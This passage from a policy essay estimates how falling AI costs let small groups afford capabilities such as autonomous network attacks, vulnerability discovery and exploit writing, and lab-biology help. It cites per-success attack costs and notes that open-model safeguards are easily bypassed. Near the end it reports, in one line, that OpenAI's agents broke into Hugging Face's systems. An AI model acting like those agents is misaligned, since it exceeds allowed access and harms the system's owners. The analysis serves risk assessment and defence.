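Crosley (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this is a ceiling because the budget also covers input tokens, which are cheaper. In July AISI published the cost of 100-million-token runs on its simulated networks with other models. A run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The average token in an $85 run cost about a sixth of Opus's list price for input, so most of the tokens were probably cached text.

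Mythos Preview's list prices were five times Opus's. If its runs used a similar mix of tokens, each would have cost about $425. GPT-5.5 was priced close to Opus, at $5 for input and $30 for output, which suggests about $90 a run. Dividing by the success rates gives the cost of one complete attack:

| Model | Attempts finished | Cost per success, all tokens at the output price | Cost per success, scaled from Opus |
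|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | $41,700 | $1,400 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | $20,800 | $710 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | $10,000 | $300 |

The lower estimates are more realistic, but they are still estimates. None of the models that AISI priced finished the attack, and Crosley notes that AISI has published no price for a run that did. There were also few attempts, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and the $1,400 could be anything from about $650 to $6,400.

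A small group could have paid any of these prices for a success, and an individual could have paid some of the lower ones. In April, then, Anthropic's restrictions on access did more than the cost of tokens to keep this ability from them. Such restrictions don't cover models that anyone can download. In July the open-weight Kimi K3 finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months.

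A real attack would probably cost more. The simulated network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to them.

Defenders could also make repeated attempts much less useful. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries. But a company that notices the first attempt can fix the vulnerability before the next one.

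There is little evidence on defended systems. Crosley describes an exercise in which a model found a five-step route through a copy of AISI's research platform for under £150 in tokens. A basic alert system detected nothing, while a more advanced one flagged some of the model's behaviour. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) says that useful tests will now probably need active defenders. Such tests are much more expensive to build, and cheaper tokens would do little to reduce the cost of the people involved.

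### The cost of finding flaws in software

Anthropic has published some costs for a different task, searching real software for unknown flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up a serious flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, along with several dozen lesser findings.

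The run that found the serious flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues say this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight." Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If only one run in a thousand could find the flaw, an individual with $1,000 could pay for about 50 runs, for a 5% chance of finding it. A small group could pay for the whole search five times. Averaged over all the findings, the search cost roughly $300 to $600 per finding.

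A similar search of FFmpeg, a program that handles video, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. Both searches relied on good automatic checks. Many of the flaws are errors in how a program uses memory, and existing tools can confirm these with almost no false alarms.

Judging how serious a flaw is takes more work, and Anthropic hired security contractors to do it. They reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Their fees would come on top of the token costs.

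After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write working code to exploit it. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 attempt this several hundred times with flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. If the two models made similar numbers of attempts and used similar numbers of tokens, the cost per success fell about 18-fold, even though each token cost five times as much. The gain came entirely from a better model, though its exact size is uncertain because Opus succeeded only twice.

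Anthropic sells these models, so it has a commercial interest in impressive results. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published the report, so it couldn't describe most of them, and outsiders had only a few examples to check.

### Can a small model do the same?

Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the ability was already much cheaper than Anthropic's announcement implied. AISLE showed small open-weight models the code containing several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. As quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, AISLE reported that all eight models detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters per token and cost 11 cents per million tokens. A slightly larger model worked out the core of the OpenBSD flaw.

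Critics replied that AISLE had removed the expensive part of the job. AISLE gave its models the relevant piece of code, often with hints, whereas Mythos Preview had searched through whole programs. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this objection, and a commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares Mythos Preview's task to finding a needle in a haystack and AISLE's to telling a needle from a single straw. By the same commenter's count, AISLE's models caught the flaw in all 18 tests where it was present but raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 tests where it wasn't.

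An error rate that high would make a search of a whole program very expensive. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (separate pieces of code), one of which has a serious flaw, and checking each takes 3,000 tokens. At 11 cents per million tokens, a small model could read the whole program for $3.30. But if it wrongly flagged two-thirds of the sound functions, someone would have to sort through about 6,700 false alarms. At 50 cents each for a stronger model to check them, that would cost about $3,300, and at $20 each for a person, about $133,000. With false alarms on only 1% of sound functions, the same checks would cost $50 or $2,000. (Apart from the price per token and the two-thirds, these figures are invented.)

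AISLE answers that nobody would use a small model alone. In a forum discussion of Fort's article (evelinag, 2026), one reader explains the company's view that a well-designed scaffold supplies the context AISLE provided by hand. Fort also argues that "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" will beat one brilliant detective (quoted in The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*).

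Fort offers stronger evidence in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. After Anthropic finished searching FreeBSD with Mythos Preview, AISLE's own system searched the same code and found three more flaws, which FreeBSD's developers confirmed. So Mythos Preview isn't the only system that can find such flaws, and it missed some.

These discoveries don't settle the dispute over cost, because they came from AISLE's complete system, which Fort says is valuable for the security expertise built into it. An amateur with a cheap model wouldn't have that expertise unless someone published a comparable system. A fair test would give a small model and Mythos Preview the same unsearched programs and count the full cost of each, including checking false alarms. AISLE's case is also weaker for attacks than for discovery, because Mythos Preview may still be better at turning flaws into working attacks,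 according to The Decoder.

### Biology needs a laboratory

Software could check the attempts in all of these hacking tests, but checking biological instructions can take a person days or weeks in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped beginners do this kind of laboratory work.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, including YouTube, but no AI models. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and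 could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. On cell culture, the core task on which participants did best, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and more people in the AI group than in the other group completed 21 of them. When they combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical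 task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Token access was evidently not the main obstacle. Participants could use the best available models as much as they liked during sessions, and they averaged 23 prompts a day. In cell culture, people who used more tokens were not clearly more likely to succeed, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a real benefit.

Labour would have cost far more than the AI. The 77 people in the AI group had a combined total of up to 12,000 laboratory hours, or about 3,000 hours for each person who completed the core tasks. At an assumed $20 an hour, labour would cost $60,000 per success, excluding equipment and materials. As with other expensive checks, a higher success rate would reduce this total, while cheaper tokens would hardly change it.

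The trial didn't test sampling many answers to each question, though. Some participants failed partly because the models gave them incorrect genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials. More attempts might have produced better answers, but the participants would have needed to recognise them, which is hard for beginners. Even a correct answer would not have given them practical laboratory skills.

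The trial also does not show that later models give beginners so little help. Hong and colleagues ended the experiment in August 2025 and published it the following February, after both Anthropic and OpenAI had released several newer models. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists either, who may be able to spot a wrong answer and already know how to carry out a right one. Measuring how much models help either group would take another laboratory trial with people, which a larger token budget could not replace.

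## How long cost keeps a capability from small groups

In April 2026 a small group could have afforded a complete attack on AISI's simulated company network, but Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. A capability that first costs $1 million would be too expensive for a group with $100,000, even if anyone could use the model. How long such a group would have to wait depends on how fast the cost falls and how soon someone releases an equally capable model for anyone to download.

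### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what happens when computation gets cheaper for everyone at once. They write the performance *p* of a trained model as

> *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money spent on training, *f*ₕ turns money into computation at current hardware prices, and *f*ₐ turns computation into performance with current algorithms. Both functions improve over time, so a given performance takes less money and a given amount of money buys more performance. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. Their example of the access effect is a program that classifies photographs with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

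The same reasoning applies to the cost of running a model. Suppose costs fall tenfold a year, and a capability would cost $100 million to use today. A developer with $10 million can afford it after one year, a small group with $100,000 after three, and an individual with $1,000 after five. By the time the group can afford it, the developer's $10 million buys what would cost $10 billion today. The group stays two years behind because the developer has a hundred times as much money and costs take two years to fall a hundredfold.

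Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will usually be the first to reach a new capability, including a dangerous one. But without rigorous testing, developers may not discover some capabilities until after the public has the model. Some dangerous tools also need little computation. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and similar programs might help someone design a biological weapon.

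The simple version of the theory assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that none of these assumptions is true. Leading developers have raised their spending quickly, from about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 to a reported $100 million or so for GPT-4, and they increasingly keep their algorithms secret. Both trends lengthen the delay before others catch up. Selling access to a model or publishing its weights shortens the delay, because users no longer have to train their own.

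The leader's advantage also shrinks when models reach what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered. Harmful tasks may have ceilings too. Once a model can reliably break into a poorly defended company, a better model adds little for that purpose, while more and more people can afford the old one.

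### Do small budgets catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models made or run on small budgets will end up almost as good as the best. They start from a published formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

> loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

*C* is the number of operations used in training. No amount of computation gets the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase in *C* cuts the part of the loss above 1.7 by about 30%.

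They then compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leading developer whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so effective computation grows about 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and about 14-fold for the leader. With these numbers, the gap in loss widens to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then narrows to about 0.09 by the tenth year. It narrows even though the leader's advantage in computation keeps growing, because additional computation reduces loss by less and less.

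A narrow gap in loss can still mean a long delay. To match the leader's loss, the small developer needs the same effective computation, which takes it 1.93 times as long to reach at these growth rates. It reaches the leader's second-year level after 3.9 years and the leader's fifth-year level after 9.7 years, so the delay grows even as the gap in loss narrows. If a dangerous capability appears at a particular loss, the delay matters more than the gap.

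Small differences in loss may also matter more on long tasks. Gundlach and colleagues consider tasks in which every one of several steps has to go right, and find that the leader's advantage lasts longer as the number of steps grows. AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps. If a single error ruined the attack, a model that got each step right 95% of the time would finish 19% of attempts, and one that managed 99% would finish 72%. (Real agents can often recover from errors, so the difference would probably be smaller.)

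Most small groups would run a model that someone else had trained, and *Meek Models* predicts that they would catch up much faster. The user can spend a fixed 1 cent per million tokens, and the size of model this buys grows ninefold a year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's 2025 study of token prices. The calculation assumes that developers train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text, which takes a hundred times the computation. The effective computation used to train the best model this user can afford therefore grows by a factor of 9 × 9 × 2.8, or about 227, each year, compared with 14 for the leading models. A user whose first affordable model has a ten-thousandth of the leader's effective computation catches up in about 3.3 years, or about 5.7 years if the affordable size grows only fivefold a year.

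Data on real models partly support this. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens with the best model at any price, and the gap between them on MMLU-Pro closed quickly. To compare training budgets, they had only parameter counts, and by that measure the gap between small and large models looked constant or even growing.

The argument assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and machine-made training data, which can teach skills that the text doesn't contain. They add that a small difference in ability can decide a contest, so a competitor with ever more computation might keep winning. For example, a hacker with last year's model may do badly against a company that defends itself with this year's.

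### When running the model is the expensive part

Publishing a model's weights spares its users the cost of training it but not the cost of running it. Ord (2025) therefore argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if new capabilities come from spending more on each answer, a downloadable model is less attractive to its users, and so less dangerous, than an equally capable model whose developer paid for the capability in training. Stealing a closed model's weights would also gain a thief less, because anyone who used the stolen model on a large scale would still have to pay most of the total cost.

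Using more computation per answer also limits how much anyone can do at once. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many.

Ord (2025) makes the argument more cautiously in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, published in October. He says only that costly inference would "somewhat" reduce the risks of open weights. But he adds that being able to buy better performance helps people who need a model to do well on just a few tasks, such as finding information that would help them get a chemical or biological weapon, because it makes more models good enough.

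Suppose an ordinary answer costs 1 cent and a dangerous one takes 10,000 times as much computation. One dangerous answer would then cost $100, and a million would cost $100 million. High running costs therefore protect against mass misuse much better than against misuse aimed at a single target.

It is less clear how far a group can make up for a weaker model by spending more money. Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much computation per answer improves a model about as much as five times as much training. But many ways of using more computation stop helping after a few tenfold increases, and getting past that point takes skilled researchers. A small group that can afford a long search might therefore lack the expertise to make good use of it.

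### The waiting time

Let *C* be the cost of a capability when it first appears, *B* a buyer's budget, and *r* the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *T* years the cost is *C* / *r*^*T*. Setting that equal to *B* and taking logarithms gives

> *T* = ln(*C* / *B*) / ln(*r*)

For a method that costs $1 million at first, the waiting times are:

| How fast the cost falls | Until it costs $100,000 | Until it costs $1,000 |
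|---|---|---|
| Thirteenfold a year (Roodman and Bye, average) | 0.9 years | 2.7 years |
| 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 0.6 years | 2.7 years |
| Fivefold a year (Gundlach and colleagues, low end) | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 40% a year, a log rate of 0.51 (Zhu) | 4.5 years | 13.5 years |

The second row assumes that the annual fall in the natural log of the cost slows evenly from 4.3 to 1.5 over two years and then stays at 1.5. During those two years, the total fall in the log after *t* years is about 4.32*t* − 0.69*t*². It reaches 2.3, a tenfold fall in cost, after seven months. After two years the cost has fallen about 350-fold, to roughly $2,900, and it reaches $1,000 eight months later. Compared with a steady thirteenfold fall each year, the group waits four months less, while the individual's wait is about the same.

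Zhu's rate describes the price of a token across the whole market, not the lowest cost of a finished task. A group that looks for the cheapest suitable model should do better than the rate implies. The rate is also very uncertain, and its 95% interval implies a wait of 2.6 to 21 years for the group.

An error in the initial cost has little effect on these dates. If the method initially costs $10 million instead of $1 million, each wait grows by 11 months if the cost falls thirteenfold a year. For the individual, the rate of decline matters more than the initial cost, because the wait is 19 months longer at fivefold a year than at thirteenfold.

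Waits could also be much shorter than any in the table. The cost of matching the o3 preview's 1,024-sample score on ARC-AGI-1 fell about 390-fold in a year, largely because better models no longer needed the samples. At that rate, a method that costs $1 million would cost $100,000 in under five months and $1,000 in 14 months. Costs can fall this fast, but one record on a test that companies were competing to beat doesn't show that they usually do.

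Costs that don't fall have the opposite effect. Suppose $50,000 of the $1 million pays for laboratory work whose price stays the same. The group can afford the method once the computation's cost falls to $50,000, which takes 1.1 years at the thirteenfold rate. The individual can never afford it, however cheap the tokens get.

### How soon open-weight models arrive

If a small group can't use the first model with a capability, it has to wait for one it can use, as well as for the cost to fall. Epoch AI tracks how far the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since January 2026 the lag has averaged four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months and 7 points.

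Developers don't all have to pay for their own discoveries, which helps explain why the lag is so short. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, developers with less computation can invent better methods of their own, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail frontier models in hacking by four to seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the lag used to be six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

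Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It found that public tests understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months would really be nearly eight. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often rent open models from outside hosts, which may run them badly.

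The wait for the cost to fall and the seven-month lag run at the same time, so a group can act once the longer of the two ends. A cost that falls thirteenfold a year falls about 4.5-fold in seven months. Cost therefore delays the small group beyond the lag only if the capability cost more than about $450,000 when it first appeared. For an individual, the threshold is about $4,500.

Almost all the hacking costs published so far are well below the group's figure. A successful Mythos Preview attack on AISI's network probably cost about $1,400, and Anthropic's whole search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000. In both cases, then, lack of access delayed the group, and price added no further delay. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, similarly argues about AI more generally that the tasks models can do today cost so little that price would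 hardly matter if those tasks were catastrophically dangerous. The commenter thinks models are still far from that point.

When developers fix a flaw in the Firefox browser, the fix appears in its public source code before users receive the update. In a report that Epoch AI published in October 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, which is the individual's budget. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because the fix shows where to look. But since the model's weights are public, no company can withdraw it.

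### Owned and rented chips

A person who runs a model on their own computer needs no provider. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model small enough to run on such a card, scored 74% in July 2025.

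Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer. The comparison is also more than a year old and covers exam questions and short answers rather than long attacks. Where small models are good enough, though, rules aimed at large models do not cover them. *Small models, big threats* (2026) studies models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which increasingly run on cheap hardware, and finds that the harmful campaigns it examined needed only modest computation.

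A gaming card suits heavy sampling better than one might expect from its price, because its owner can leave it running. Suppose a card generates 1,000 tokens a second across many parallel attempts (an invented speed). In a day it could make 3,600 attempts of 24,000 tokens each. A million attempts would take about nine months, and the only costs would be the card and the electricity. The individual with $1,000 can't buy the card, but the small group could buy 40 and finish in a week.

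Larger models need rented chips. Eight of Nvidia's GB200 chips are enough to run Kimi K2.6. At an assumed $5 an hour each, they cost $960 a day, so the individual could rent them for one day and the group for more than three months. Epoch AI's estimate for a full rack implies about 44,000 tokens a second for eight chips when requests are short. At that speed, a million tokens would cost 25 cents, compared with Moonshot's list price of $4.

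A beginner who reached only a tenth of that speed would pay $2.50, still less than the list price. But long tasks can run at a fortieth of that speed, which would raise the cost to $10. Renting chips therefore saves money mainly on large numbers of short attempts. On longer work, a group's main reason to rent would be to hide its activity from the model's provider.

### Obstacles that cheap tokens don't remove

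A developer can keep a dangerous model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or sell it with safeguards that block harmful requests. Either restriction works only until an equally capable open-weight model appears. According to The Decoder, AISI found the safeguards on open models easy to bypass, because nobody controls access to the models. Restrictions also fail if someone steals the weights. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves, all better equipped than a typical small group.

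Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies renting out chips check who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and shut down models that are doing harm. They note that a few cloud companies own a large share of the world's AI chips. A big search should be the easiest to notice, because a million attempts at 24,000 tokens each come to 24 billion tokens, an unusual order from a new customer. Renting eight chips for a day would attract much less attention, and using a gaming card at home would attract none. Customer checks should therefore hinder expensive attacks more than cheap ones, and they will matter less as attacks get cheaper.

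Lack of skill remains an obstacle for longer in some fields than in others. A model that can plan and carry out a cyberattack by itself supplies most of the skill needed, although someone still has to set it up, choose a target and use the resulting access to make money or cause damage. Laboratory work depends on manual skill, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues, few beginners completed the core tasks even with free use of the best models.

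Materials are the obstacle a model can do least to remove. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for made-to-order DNA, so that someone who knows how to make a pathogen still can't get what they need. These controls don't weaken when tokens get cheaper. No equivalent exists for hacking, which needs only a computer and a connection to the target.

### What defenders can do with the delay

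AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders who have the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. In software, that mostly means finding and fixing flaws. If users install a fix during those months, the flaw is gone by the time more attackers can exploit it.

A delay helps even if it is too short for defenders to fix every flaw. If they fix flaws at a steady pace and need a year to fix them all, attackers can still use two-thirds of the flaws after a four-month delay and 42% after a seven-month delay.

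Another reason for optimism, according to Pilz and colleagues, is that defenders can stay ahead. By the time small groups get this year's capability, large developers will have something better and can use it to protect others. Near a performance ceiling, the developers' models may be no better than the attackers', but developers can still run many more copies. Someone has to pay for these defences, and Pilz and colleagues think governments may need to commission them because developers may not build them unprompted.

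A high initial price can also allow time to study a new capability. Ord suggests that the first AI systems to match human workers may cost more than the workers do. Researchers could then examine these systems, and political leaders could see demonstrations, before the systems changed society. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which only a few large organisations have the most powerful models, so regulators can concentrate on those organisations. They also warn that a few organisations could use the same period to gather power.

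But several facts suggest that the delay is too short. Organisations are slow to change. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can. Over 99% of the flaws Anthropic found with Mythos Preview were still unpatched when it described its searches. The Firefox attacks show that publishing a fix can also tell attackers where the flaw is. Publishing thousands of fixes during the delay will therefore help only the users who install them promptly.

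Defenders also don't always know when the delay began, because short tests can miss a capability that at first appears only when a model is sampled many times. If costs fall thirteenfold a year, a method that initially costs $1 million and goes unnoticed for 11 months will already be within the small group's budget when defenders discover it.

Open models help some defenders too. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for flaws. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated. Both could be right about different defenders, since a software company with its own security staff can start using a free model within days, while a hospital with old equipment may gain nothing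 from it.

The value of delay also depends on whether a defence exists. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A few years' delay would then only postpone the harm, unless governments used the time to control the materials. They therefore recommend that governments watch for capabilities that strongly favour attackers and prepare in advance to limit their spread, since publishing a model's weights is irreversible.
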